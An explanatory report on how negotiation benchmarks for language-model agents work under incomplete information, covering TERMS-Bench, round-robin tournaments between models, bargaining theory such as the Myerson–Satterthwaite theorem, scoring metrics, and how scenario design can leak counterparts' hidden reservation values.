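# Negotiation benchmarks for AI agents under incomplete information

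## What is bargaining under incomplete information, and what does a benchmark of it measure?

Bargaining under incomplete information is negotiation in which each party knows its own limit but has to guess the other's. In the simplest case, a buyer and a seller negotiate the price of one item. Each has a *reservation value*, the worst price it will accept, which is a minimum for the seller and a maximum for the buyer. Because each side keeps its reservation value private, they can fail to trade when a trade would have helped both. They can also waste time negotiating when no price would be acceptable to both.

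Researchers now use this problem to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A negotiation benchmark gives the model a role and a reservation value, has it bargain with a *counterpart* (a program, a second language model or a person) and scores the outcomes of many negotiations. The benchmark's designers choose both reservation values, so they know exactly how good each deal was. The bargainers do not know this, and observers of real markets seldom do.

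### One sale in numbers

Suppose the seller will take no less than 40 and the buyer will pay no more than 60. Any price from 40 to 60 leaves both at least as well off as walking away. This range is the *zone of possible agreement*, and here it is 20 wide. If they settle at 47, the seller gains 7 and the buyer gains 13. Each side's *surplus share* is its gain divided by the width of the zone, so the seller's share is 0.35 and the buyer's is 0.65. The gains add up to 20 at any price in the zone, so the price only affects how they are split, but without a deal both sides gain zero.

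The buyer cannot work out its own share because it does not know the seller's minimum. It paid 13 less than its limit, which is most of the zone if the seller's minimum was 45 (a zone 15 wide), but only about a quarter of it if the minimum was 10 (a zone 50 wide).

If the seller's minimum is instead 60 and the buyer's maximum is 50, at least one of them loses at any price. At 55, for example, each loses 5. The right result of such a *no-deal episode* is no agreement, so a model that closes every negotiation gets all of these episodes wrong. But the early rounds look the same whether or not a deal is possible, since a seller who opens at 90 may have a minimum of 40 or 60. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) blame models' failures to walk away on training that rewards fluency and agreeableness.

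### Earlier tests and TERMS-Bench

In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which predates language models, programs exchanged structured offers without conversation. Lewis and colleagues (2017) and He and colleagues (2018) trained systems to bargain in ordinary English, and by 2024 NegotiationArena had general-purpose language models bargaining with one another.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) presents TERMS-Bench, the running example from here on. The team of eight, almost all from Stanford University, built it because they were dissatisfied with tests in which one language model negotiates with another, where either side may be at fault for a bad result. In TERMS-Bench, the agent being tested negotiates with a program whose rules and hidden values the researchers can inspect. A separate language model only puts the program's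 decisions into words.

The benchmark tested twelve leading language models from spring 2026 and the older, smaller GPT-4o-mini. It has three types of scenario: feasible sales, feasible sales in which the counterpart is in more of a hurry, and episodes in which no deal is feasible. Each type includes the same six *counterpart families*, groups of counterparts that share rules of behaviour. Each model plays 100 episodes for every pairing of type and family, which makes 3 × 6 × 100 = 1,800 negotiations, 1,200 of them feasible and 600 not. In each set of 100, the model buys in half the episodes and sells in the other half, and it makes the opening offer in half of each.

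### The rules of play

Most of these benchmarks use *alternating offers*. On its turn, a party names a price, accepts the other side's latest price, or leaves. The sale at 47 might have started with the seller asking 80 and the buyer offering 30. The seller then came down to 62, the buyer went up to 42, the seller asked 52, and the buyer offered 47, which the seller accepted. Each side can learn from the other's prices. Once the seller has asked 52, the buyer can conclude that the seller's minimum is no higher than 52, provided the seller never asks for less than its minimum.

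In TERMS-Bench, a move consists of a decision, a price if the decision is to make an offer, and a message in plain language. A buyer may not lower its earlier offer, and a seller may not raise its own. The negotiation ends when either side accepts or leaves, or when the rounds run out. Only the decision and the price count towards the outcome. Bergemann and colleagues separate offers from talk in the same way, because in free conversation a scorer often cannot tell whether "50" is a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market.

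Delay has to leave bargainers worse off, or both sides could repeat their opening prices forever. One way to model this is discounting, which Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues use in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (2024). A gain shrinks by a constant factor with each round of delay, so with a factor of 0.9, a gain of 13 is worth about 9.5 after three rounds. They wrote "You are a busy agent" into the prompt instead of giving the model a discount factor, then estimated the model's patience from the prices it agreed to.

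TERMS-Bench uses a deadline instead. A deal in the tenth and last round is worth as much to the tested model as a deal in the first, but the model gets nothing if there is no deal by then. The counterpart, a program, also has a hidden *urgency* between 0 and 1. Higher urgency makes it quicker to accept and concede, but doesn't change what the deal is worth to either party.

An *outside option* is what a party gets if the talks fail. If the buyer in the example could find the same item elsewhere for 52, it would refuse to pay more than 52 here, even if the item were worth more to it, and the zone would shrink from 40–60 to 40–52. Zhang and colleagues set the outside option to zero for both sides in the main test, so leaving brings neither a reward nor a penalty, and the model can decide when to leave from its reservation value alone.

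The model receives its role, its own reservation value, the permitted price range, the round number, and recent offers and messages. It does not receive the *counterpart type*, which consists of the other side's reservation value, urgency and *stance* (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive).

### Three scores and one identity

The simplest score is the *agreement rate*, the share of feasible negotiations that end in a deal. It ignores the price, so a buyer who pays 59.99 every time has a perfect agreement rate but gains almost nothing.

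Surplus share takes the price into account. For each feasible negotiation the scorer divides the tested model's gain by the width of the zone, enters zero if there was no deal, and averages over all feasible negotiations. *Surplus share given agreement* is the same average taken over closed deals only. If a model closes *m* of *n* feasible negotiations, the negotiations without a deal add nothing to the sum, so

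$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{deals}}\frac{\text{gain}}{\text{width}}\;=\;\frac{m}{n}\times\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{deals}}\frac{\text{gain}}{\text{width}}$$

Surplus share equals agreement rate times surplus share given agreement. A model that closes 80% of its feasible negotiations and keeps 0.60 of the zone when it does has a surplus share of 0.48. So does a model that closes 96% and keeps 0.50. Anyone trying to improve either model would want to know whether it loses deals by holding out, like the first, or gives away money to close them, like the second. In the published figures, GPT-4o-mini closed 52.2% of its feasible negotiations and kept 0.363 of the zone on average when it did, which gives its surplus share of 0.189.

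Names for these metrics vary between papers. Bergemann and colleagues use "surplus share" for a measure that covers only negotiations that reach a deal, so it corresponds to "surplus share given agreement" in this report. A model can score high on this measure by walking away from every difficult sale, which is a reason to read it alongside the agreement rate.

Surplus share can also be negative. If the tested model is the seller with a minimum of 40 and sells at 38, Zhang and colleagues score the deal −2/20, or −0.1, and also record a violation. In no-deal episodes, they count *false agreements*, meaning any deals reached, instead of surplus share, because there is no surplus to share. The TERMS-Bench program never offers or accepts a price beyond its own limit, so any deal in a no-deal episode means that the tested model violated its own limit.

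Deng and colleagues instead measure the total gain of both sides across all negotiations as a fraction of the total available. Suppose one sale with a zone 2 wide falls through, and another with a zone 20 wide closes at the midpoint. The agreement rate is 50% and each side's average surplus share is 0.25, but the parties together realised 20 of the 22 available, or 91%. Failing to agree when the zone is narrow lowers this measure only slightly, but lowers the other two as much as failing when the zone is wide.

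### Why two strategic bargainers leave gains behind

A score of 100% would mean that every feasible negotiation ends in agreement and no gain is wasted. Even competent bargainers cannot reach it when both sides have private values and each tries to get the best deal for itself.

Buyers and sellers can miss deals that would benefit both because each can gain by misreporting its value. Suppose they each report a value and trade at the midpoint. If the buyer's maximum is 60, the seller's minimum is 40, and both report honestly, the buyer pays 50. If the buyer reports 50 instead, it pays 45. The seller can likewise raise the price by reporting a higher minimum. When both misreport and the buyer's true maximum is only slightly above the seller's true minimum, the buyer's reported value falls below the seller's and they don't trade.

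Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no cleverer set of rules gets around this. Their theorem concerns a buyer and a seller whose values are independent of each other, each spread over a continuous range without gaps, with the two ranges overlapping. No rules of trade can then have all of the following properties at once:

- each side does best by acting on its true value, given that the other does so too;
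- each side, knowing its own value, expects not to lose by taking part;
- no outsider puts in money;
- the item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

Although the theorem requires honest reports, it covers haggling, sealed bids and every other bargaining procedure with voluntary participation. For any equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by deviating alone) of any bargaining game, one can build an honest-report version with the same outcomes by asking both parties for their values and then playing their strategies for them.

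Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility theorem requires continuous ranges of values. They give a counterexample in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, each with probability one half. Trading at 2 whenever both are willing then achieves every worthwhile trade. A benchmark with only a handful of possible values could likewise allow agents to achieve 100% of the worthwhile trades.

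To see the size of the loss, suppose each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a game in which the two sides submit sealed prices and trade at the average of the two prices if the buyer's is at least the seller's. In equilibrium, a seller with value *s* asks ⅔*s* + 25, and a buyer with value *v* bids ⅔*v* + 8⅓.

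The buyer's rule comes from weighing two effects of raising a bid. Given how sellers ask, the asking price is equally likely to fall anywhere from 25 to about 92. A buyer who raises a bid *b* by one unit makes a few more deals, each worth *v* − *b* to them, but pays half a unit more on every deal they would have made anyway. The number of those deals is proportional to *b* − 25. The gain and the loss are equal when *v* − *b* = (*b* − 25)/2, so the best bid is *b* = ⅔*v* + 8⅓. The seller's rule follows from the same argument with the roles reversed.

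Under these rules, the seller in the opening example, with a minimum of 40, asks 51.67, and the buyer, with a maximum of 60, bids 48.33. The sale falls through even though the buyer's maximum is 20 above the seller's minimum. With a maximum of 70, the buyer would have bid 55 and paid 53.33. Setting the bid equal to the ask shows that trade happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25, a quarter of the range.

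How much does this cost? Rescale the range to run from 0 to 1 and write *g* for the gap between the two values. A rule that caught every worthwhile trade would produce an expected gain of

$$\int_0^1 g(1-g)\,dg=\frac{1}{6},\qquad\text{and equilibrium play yields}\qquad\int_{1/4}^1 g(1-g)\,dg=\frac{9}{64}.$$

The ratio is 27/32, about 84%. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game does better with these uniform values. To capture the remaining 16%, an outsider would have to subsidize the pair by at least 1/6, which equals the entire expected gain from trade.

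The three scores differ widely for this same play. Only 9/16 of the feasible pairs trade, so the agreement rate is 56%. The pairs that fail to trade are those with the least to gain, so 84% of the possible gains are still realized. Each side's average surplus share, counting every failed negotiation as zero, is 0.28. Someone who expected values near 1 would mistake the losses caused by private information for bad bargaining.

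The 84% figure applies to uniformly distributed values. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best feasible rules secure at least half of the full gains whatever the distributions, and that no higher guarantee is possible. A benchmark's ceiling therefore depends on how its designers draw the values. It also depends on what the parties know, because the theory assumes that both know the distributions (*Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, 2026).

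Language models need not play an equilibrium. Deng and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model of the time, bargain without any information about each other's values. The copies traded about 92% of the time, which the paper compares with an upper bound of about 74% from related theoretical models. The comparison is loose. The 74% matches the 0.736 that Liu and colleagues list as the old upper bound on the guaranteed share of gains, so it seems to be a share of the gains from trade under unfavourable distributions, while the 92% is the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

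Even so, two models can outdo equilibrium play without contradicting the theorem, which limits only parties who each do the best they can against the other. A model that concedes sooner than it should lets more trades through but does worse itself. Bergemann and colleagues, whose five models also played one another, cite the theorem as context for the gains that even the strongest left unrealised. That is fair, but some of those missed deals may be mistakes.

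### The ceiling against a fixed program

The theorem's limit no longer applies when the counterpart is a fixed program, because the argument assumes that both parties adjust their strategies to their own advantage. A fixed program can react to the offers it receives, as the one in TERMS-Bench does, but it follows a written rule and will not change that rule when buyers learn to exploit it.

Under the default settings of TERMS-Bench, a neutral counterpart of middling urgency, facing a model that has not recently conceded anything, gives up about 26% of the remaining distance to its reservation value with each counter-offer. Ignoring random noise, a seller program with a minimum of 40 that opens at 80 would come down to about 70, then 62, then 56, and reach about 43 by its ninth counter-offer. A buyer with a maximum of 60 that waited and accepted at the end would keep about 87% of the range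 between the two limits. No sensible human seller would keep conceding like this to a buyer who never moved. Waiting is still risky, because the program may walk away in the second half of the negotiation if the buyer keeps offering less than the seller's minimum.

That leaves one party with the decision problem of finding the policy that earns the most, on average, against this program. Zhang and colleagues know all the program's rules, so they can compute an approximately optimal policy, the *reference policy*, by working backwards from the last round. At each point, the calculation compares accepting, leaving and every possible offer, weighted by how probable each counterpart type is after the moves so far. Even this policy cannot capture the whole zone, because the counterpart's reservation value is uncertain and the program's acceptances are partly random. Dividing the models' surplus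 shares by their reported percentages of the reference result puts the reference policy at roughly 0.9 of the zone. That is far above the 0.28 per side in the uniform sealed-price game, though the two settings draw their values differently.

Zhang and colleagues are themselves unclear on this point in an appendix, where they describe surplus share as measured relative to the Myerson–Satterthwaite ceiling. Their formula divides by the full width of the zone, which Myerson and Satterthwaite proved two strategic parties cannot always realise. When a model bargains against their program, the full width is an adequate unit of measurement, but the reference policy better indicates how much of it the model could have obtained.

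## Should the counterpart be another language model or a fixed program?

Zhang and colleagues could compute a reference policy only because they wrote the counterpart themselves. Most other recent benchmarks have one language model bargain with another, and nobody can compute the best reply to a counterpart whose rules are unknown. These benchmarks are more realistic, however, because an AI agent that buys or sells for a company will increasingly meet other AI agents, which do not follow a published concession formula.

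When two language models negotiate, either may be responsible for the result. How much this matters depends on how much a model's score changes when its counterpart does, and several teams have now published measurements of that change.

### The same model against different counterparts

On 5 December 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) relayed news from Yale University about a contest among five leading AI models, which it did not name. The research behind it is the April paper by Bergemann and colleagues, who ran a *round-robin* among DeepSeek-V3-0324, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each model bargained with every other model and with a copy of itself, as buyer and as seller. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 product listings, 400 of them feasible. The models all date from 2025, so the ranking is weak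 evidence about current models, but the pattern of scores is directly relevant to the choice of counterpart.

OpenAI's o3 came first in both roles. In closed deals it kept 47.2% of the zone as a buyer and 77.0% as a seller, averaged over its five counterparts. As a buyer, it kept 61.8% against DeepSeek but only 32.3% against a copy of itself.

In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 did better as a buyer than DeepSeek when both faced the same five sellers, by 47.2% to 35.1%. Running each model only against itself would have been cheaper, but it would have reversed the ranking, with DeepSeek at 48.5% and o3 at 32.3%. In self-play, o3 did badly as a buyer because the seller was also o3, the toughest seller in the tournament.

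Self-play, in which a model bargains with a copy of itself, cannot rank models by how much they extract from a deal. The buyer's and seller's shares of a closed deal add up to 1, so the model's average over the two roles is 0.5 however well it bargains. Self-play can still measure how often the two copies agree, how long they take and which role gets the larger share.

The counterpart also determines which mistakes a benchmark detects. In no-deal episodes, GPT-4.1 sold below its own minimum in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3. Its average over all five buyers was 2.30%, which is 11.5% divided by five, so it made no such sales to the other four. Gemini-2.5-Flash also sold below its minimum only to o3, in 9.5% of their negotiations, for an average of 1.90%. Testing with any one of the other four buyers alone would have missed this mistake in both sellers.

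*AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) presents a much broader benchmark, run mostly as self-play. Of its 111 tasks, 31 are basic exercises and the other 80 place each of ten business scenarios in eight market structures. The scenarios range from the sale of a used smartphone to the acquisition of a business, and the market structures range from one buyer, one seller and one product to several of each. Such breadth is easier to reach with language models on both sides, because a model can play a landlord or a supplier of raw materials without anyone writing new bargaining rules for it.

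The scoring also shows the limits of self-play. A deal within the zone earns each side 45 points plus up to 55 for its share of the zone, and both totals shrink by 1% for each round of delay. Before that deduction, the two sides' points add up to 145 at any price. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 63.5 as a buyer and 76.1 as a seller, while GPT-5.2 scored 58.5 and 81.1. Because both pairs add up to 139.6, GPT-5.2's five-point lead as a seller equals its five-point deficit as a buyer, and neither difference means that it bargains better or worse than Claude.

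Liu and colleagues also had the models play one another on simple tasks with one buyer, one seller and one product. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the five, had an overall score of 65.0 on these tasks, where the score is highest for quick deals near the midpoint. In self-play on tasks with one buyer and one seller, it scored 27.9. The two sets of tasks are not identical, but much of the increase probably came from stronger counterparts closing deals that would have timed out between two copies of Llama.

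### Swapping who sells

The best data on mixed pairings of newer models come from *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), which reports 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in a supply-contract game. The seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and the buyer can resell it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller initially considers the two averages equally likely. The buyer and seller have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

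The baseline is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, an equilibrium in which both sides also update their beliefs correctly from each other's moves. In equilibrium, the two sides would settle after 1.25 rounds on average, but models playing against copies of themselves took 2.98. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the greatest possible joint profit, leaving aside the cost of delay.

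In a further 1,440 negotiations, the strongest model from each company faced the other two as both buyer and seller. The table shows the buyer's percentage share of the joint profit, calculated from the shares and differences that Liang and Xu report. The diagonal shows results for each model negotiating against itself.

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
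| GPT-5.2 | 37.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54.3 | 53.9 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1 | 61.2 | 91.4 |

Gemini gets 54.3% when it buys from GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 gets 43.0% when it buys from Gemini, a difference of 11.3 points. The same swap makes a difference of 17.8 points between Gemini and Qwen and 7.3 between GPT and Qwen, which Liang and Xu summarize as a range of 7 to 18 points. The differences are roughly additive, since Gemini's lead over GPT plus GPT's lead over Qwen is 18.6 points, close to Gemini's 17.8-point lead over Qwen.

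Qwen's 91.4% in self-play could mean that it is a strong buyer or a weak seller. Liang and Xu emphasise its weakness as a seller, since it kept only 27.3% on average against the other companies' models. But the table shows that Qwen is also the best buyer of the three, getting more than GPT or Gemini from every seller. Its average as a buyer in the mixed pairings is still lower than Gemini's (60.2% against 66.7%), because Gemini's average includes buying from Qwen and Qwen's does not. So even a mixed tournament can rank models wrongly if they face different counterparts.

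The benefit of a better model also depends on its counterpart. Replacing a GPT-5-mini buyer with GPT-5.2 raised the buyer's share by 2.7 points (from 35.2% to 37.9%) when GPT-5.2 was the seller, and by 10.4 points (from 41.9% to 52.3%) when GPT-5-mini was the seller.

Liang and Xu examine how four factors affect the buyer's share: patience (the discount factor that the prompt assigns to each side and discloses to both), the buyer's demand type, who proposes first and the model's capability tier. Together, these factors explain only 15.4% of the variance. Patience accounts for 90% of that explained variance, or about 14% of the total. The analysis does not include the company behind the model, although the average buyer's share in self-play was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's.

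Patience still had a large effect. In self-play, buyers got 40.2% of the profit when their discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, and 70.9% when the two were swapped. Discounting should change the division, so this is not just sensitivity to wording. In equilibrium, the buyer's share would have risen from about 13% to about 91%. The models' split moved in the right direction but less than half as far.

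An equilibrium is also a different standard from the reference policy in TERMS-Bench. It describes two ideal bargainers, so it is the wrong target for a model that is buying from Qwen3-Max and could profitably demand more. That model should be compared with the best reply to Qwen3-Max, which nobody can calculate without knowing how Qwen3-Max will respond to every offer.

### A program for the price, a language model for the words

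The counterpart in TERMS-Bench combines a fixed program with a language model. On its turn, the program makes its decision and sets any price, then draws a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a posture (concede, hold or pressure). GPT-5.2 then writes a message to match. If the program has lowered its price from 62 to 56 and drawn "pressure", GPT-5.2 might write a curt warning or a long complaint about costs, but the offer stays at 56.

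One benefit is clean scoring. Liang and Xu let their models write freely alongside their formal offers and used GPT-4o-mini to extract the final terms from each conversation. This mostly worked. When they used another company's model to repeat the extraction on 300 of the negotiations, the two models always agreed on whether there was a deal. Liang and Xu still had to correct four contracts in which a GPT-4o-mini bargainer had given a price per unit instead of the total. TERMS-Bench doesn't need this extraction step because it keeps prices separate from messages.

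The hybrid also lets researchers vary the counterpart's wording separately from its pricing. Zhang and colleagues compared families whose messages carry informative cues with otherwise similar families whose messages are muted. All 13 models earned a smaller share of the surplus against the informative families. The drop ranged from 0.009 to 0.063, though for four models it was within the margin of error. Since GPT-5.2 has no influence on the price, the extra loss must come from how the tested models react to the messages.

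Liang and Xu report a related result for two copies of GPT-5-mini bargaining with each other. When they allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, so the words had evidently been helping the seller. But the restriction applied to both sides, so the experiment cannot show whether the seller was persuasive or the buyer was easily persuaded.

The drawback of the hybrid is that the tested model's words have no effect on the counterpart, even though the counterpart's words can affect the tested model. The program reacts only to the tested model's prices and pattern of concessions, so the model gains nothing from a good argument for a lower price and can bluff without risk of annoying anyone. This kind of benchmark measures how well a model reads and sets prices while receiving messages from the counterpart, which is only part of negotiating.

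### Stability against realism

A language model used as a counterpart changes whenever its maker updates it. Results against the fixed TERMS-Bench program give a rough idea of how much. Surplus share fell from 0.694 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.660 for its successor, Opus 4.7, and rose from 0.531 for GPT-5.4 to 0.606 for GPT-5.5. If one of these models were the counterpart in another benchmark, an update could make the test easier or harder even if the models being tested stayed the same.

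Researchers can limit this by freezing one version. Bergemann and colleagues did so when they trained small models to negotiate, using GPT-4.1 as the only opponent. They wanted to keep rewards comparable during training and avoid two learning models developing bad habits together. A frozen model is stable as long as its maker keeps it available, but its rules remain unknown, so there is still no reference policy. The hybrid also depends on a model, but less so. If OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.2, the TERMS-Bench program would need another model to word its messages, but its prices would stay the same.

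Results from games between language models can also be unreliable in ways that are hard to see from a leaderboard. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) reran an earlier benchmark of this type with more models. It found that some comparisons in the original set-up were unfair and that results were sensitive to how the benchmark was configured.

A model can do well against a fixed program just by finding its habits. The TERMS-Bench program, for example, steadily concedes to a buyer who never moves. Older competitions had a similar problem with fixed scenarios. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) recounts how MiCRO, a strategy that does not model its opponent, beat the strongest entrants from four editions of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. MiCRO won by exploiting regularities in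 the scenarios, so its success does not show that understanding an opponent is useless in negotiation.

Their own experiment shows that a series of isolated negotiations can miss the effect of competition. They put nine programmed or trained negotiators into a simulated freight market, where shippers and carriers bargain over prices and a matching procedure then decides which deals go ahead. One carrier agent had learned only from isolated negotiations. When shippers became scarce and it had to compete with other carriers, the share of cases in which it found a partner fell from 62% to 16%. However, none of its rivals was a language model. Its training had lacked competition, which a benchmark can add with programs as easily as with language models.

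A fixed program can also be a strong opponent. In the same market, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues tested nine language models against the two strongest programs. The language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons by a statistically significant margin and won none. This evidence is limited, though, and frontier models might do much better. The models tested had 1 to 72 billion parameters and ran on a single workstation. One of them, deepseek-r1:70b, found a partner only 2.5% of the time because its answers kept exceeding a 90-second limit.

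### Which counterpart for which question

A developer who wants to know why a model loses money needs a fixed program as the counterpart. With one, Zhang and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of each counterpart type after every move and give these probabilities to the tested model. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the reference policy, so poor guessing about the counterpart explained little of the gap. No one could run that experiment with o3 as the counterpart. A program is also better for checking whether a new version of an agent has improved, because both versions face the same behaviour.

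Testing how agents negotiate with each other requires a round-robin. A company choosing a model to sell with would want to know that Qwen3-Max gives away most of the profit against each of its two rivals, and that o3 as a buyer can push some sellers below their own limits. A fixed program might reproduce such pressure, but only if its designer had anticipated it. Liang and Xu point out that Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with thousands of suppliers. As suppliers adopt their own agents, pairings like these will affect how much real companies earn.

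Testing whether a strategy still works when others are also using clever strategies requires adaptive or varied opponents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, with over 180,000 negotiations run between the entries. How much prompts matter relative to models is still unsettled. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a market of Claude agents trading books, the choice of model made more difference than the instructions.

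A model's score in a round-robin depends on which opponents are chosen. o3's 47.2% as a buyer is an average over five particular sellers, and it would have been higher with more sellers like DeepSeek and lower with more like o3. *PieArena* (2026) presents play between models as a ranking signal that is hard to saturate, because the opponents improve too. This is an advantage over a fixed program, against which good enough models will eventually all reach the maximum score. But improving opponents can also lower a model's score when its own bargaining hasn't changed. For most purposes it seems best to diagnose a model against a program first, then check the conclusions against a varied pool of language models and publish the result of every pairing along with the average.

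Neither a language model nor a fixed program is a good stand-in for a person. *LLM Rationalis?*, a comparison of human negotiators with four language models, found that people adapted smoothly to the situation and inferred the other side's position. The models took positions at the extremes of the zone of possible agreement and aimed for fixed points regardless of who had leverage.

Negotiators can earn similar scores while behaving differently. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, put people, language models and programs based on Bayesian calculation into the same bargaining game. The programs gained the most, but their offers were often rejected. People and language models gained similar amounts, but the models made cautious, generous offers that others seldom refused, while the people took more risks and were more concerned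 with fairness.

Tests with human counterparts would show whether a model's tactics still work against someone who may turn down a profitable deal because it seems unfair. Designers of fixed programs could also use these tests to learn how fast real sellers concede and when they walk away. Zhang and colleagues accept that human studies are still needed to find out whether their results carry over to people.

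Studies with human counterparts are slow and hard to control. A researcher can reset a program after every negotiation, but a person remembers the last one and changes tactics, which is why Liang and Xu left people out. The samples are also small. PieArena has 167 human negotiation sessions, compared with more than 25,000 between language models, and the human sessions all took place at one elite business school.

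## How are reservation values drawn so that they stay hidden?

The tested model should be able to learn about its counterpart's reservation value only by bargaining. A *leak* is anything in the set-up that lets the model work out the hidden value, or whether a deal is possible, without bargaining. A model that exploits a leak can score well without negotiating well.

### A midpoint, a width and a sign

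Prices in the main TERMS-Bench test run from 0 to 100. For each feasible episode, the scenario generator of Zhang and colleagues draws a midpoint *m* and a width *z*, then places the two reservation values around the midpoint:

$$r_{\text{buyer}} = m + \frac{z}{2},\qquad r_{\text{seller}} = m - \frac{z}{2}$$

With a midpoint of 50 and a width of 20, the buyer's maximum is 60 and the seller's minimum is 40, as in the opening example. For a no-deal episode, the generator draws a gap instead of a width and reverses the signs, so a midpoint of 50 and a gap of 20 give the buyer a maximum of 40 and the seller a minimum of 60.

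Drawing the zone's width directly lets the designers choose how many episodes are feasible and how much room each one leaves. With the simpler method of drawing each value independently between 0 and 100, as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-price game, half of all episodes would be infeasible, and narrow zones would be more common than wide ones. Zhang and colleagues do not state the smallest and largest widths, because two of their appendices each refer to the other for the numbers. They report that the middle half of the widths lies between 17 and 32, which fits a uniform draw from about 10 to 40.

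Every feasible episode has a no-deal twin. The generator draws one random percentile for the pair, so if the width of the feasible zone is at the 30th percentile of the permitted widths, the gap in the twin is at the 30th percentile of the permitted gaps. The counterpart's stance and the ambition of its opening price are the same in both. Its urgency is also the same, except when the feasible episode deliberately makes the counterpart more urgent.

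Without this matching, a model could appear to recognise hopeless negotiations when it was reacting to something else. Suppose the no-deal episodes also had more aggressive counterparts. A model that walked out on anyone aggressive would then get a good score for spotting infeasible deals, although it had never compared any prices. When only the sign of the gap differs, a model that leaves one twin and stays in the other must be responding to the sign, or to something that follows from it. (The sizes match exactly only if the permitted widths and gaps have the same limits.)

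The tested model's own limit depends on the sign. In the twins above, a model playing the buyer has a maximum of 60 when a deal is possible and 40 when it isn't. Over many episodes, buyers' limits are therefore higher in feasible negotiations than in infeasible ones, and sellers' limits are lower.

How much this reveals depends on how widely the midpoints vary, and Zhang and colleagues specify only that they lie within the price bounds. Suppose that midpoints are spread evenly from 20 to 80 and that every width and gap is 20. Buyers' limits then run from 30 to 90 in feasible episodes and from 10 to 70 in no-deal ones. A buyer who knows these ranges can be sure that a deal is possible if their limit is above 70, and impossible if it is below 30. With equal numbers of both kinds of episode, such a buyer could classify two thirds of them correctly from the limit alone, compared with half by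 guessing.

The tested models aren't given the ranges and carry no memory between episodes, so this weak leak probably helped them little. It would be more useful to a model trained on thousands of such episodes. A designer could remove it by keeping the tested model's limit the same in both twins and changing only the counterpart's. The buyer's maximum would be 60 in both, while the seller's minimum would be 40 in one and 80 in the other.

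### What a first offer gives away

The counterpart's opening price has to depend on its reservation value, since a seller with a minimum of 70 cannot open at 50. But if the dependence is too regular, the model can work out the reservation value from the opening price.

Take a seller with minimum *r* that opens some fraction *d* of the way from its minimum to the top of the scale. Its opening price is

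$$p = r + d\,(100 - r),\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{p-100d}{1-d}$$

If the seller always opens halfway (*d* = 0.5), a buyer who sees an opening price of 80 would know, before making an offer, that the seller's minimum is exactly 60.

The TERMS-Bench program instead draws a new fraction between 0.2 and 0.8 for each episode. An opening price of 80 is then consistent with any minimum from 0 (if the fraction was 0.8) to 75 (if it was 0.2). This calculation leaves out the program's adjustments to the fraction for urgency and stance, and the little noise it adds.

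After an opening of 80, the seller's possible minimums, from 0 to 75, are not equally likely. A seller with a minimum of 75 can open only between 80 and 95, while one with a minimum of 0 can open anywhere between 20 and 80, a range four times as wide. If all minimums were equally likely beforehand, an opening of 80 is therefore four times as likely to come from the first seller as from the second. The probability of a minimum *r* is proportional to 1/(100 − *r*), and the chances are even that it lies above or below 50. A buyer with a maximum of 60 still can't tell whether a deal is possible.

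Extreme openings reveal more. By the same simplified rule, a seller who opens at 95 has a minimum of at least 75, so the buyer could conclude at once that no deal was possible. Such leaks are hard to avoid on a scale that stops at 100, although the adjustments for stance and urgency loosen the bound.

### What later offers give away

If the buyer doesn't move, the program concedes a constant share of the remaining distance to its limit. Without noise, the buyer could therefore work out the limit from three prices, even without knowing the share.

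Suppose the seller asks 80, then 69.6, then 61.9. The first drop is 10.4 and the second is 7.7, about 74% as large. If the drops kept shrinking at this rate, they would total 10.4/(1 − 0.74) = 40, which puts the seller's minimum at 80 − 40 = 40.

Random noise in the prices prevents this. Its standard deviation is at least 1 point in every counterpart family. With a third price of 62.9, the same calculation would have given a minimum of about 51, and with 60.9, about 16. One point of noise is enough to spoil the estimate early on, when the seller is still far from its limit.

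The seller's minimum becomes easier to infer towards the end of the negotiation. The seller program never goes below its minimum, so when a concession plus noise would take the price too low, the program sets it to exactly the minimum and keeps it there. A buyer who hears the same price several times in a row can reasonably infer that the seller can go no lower. A single repetition is weak evidence, because the program also repeats its price when noise would otherwise have raised it. This leak is harmless because real sellers also stall near their limits, and a good negotiator should notice when they do.

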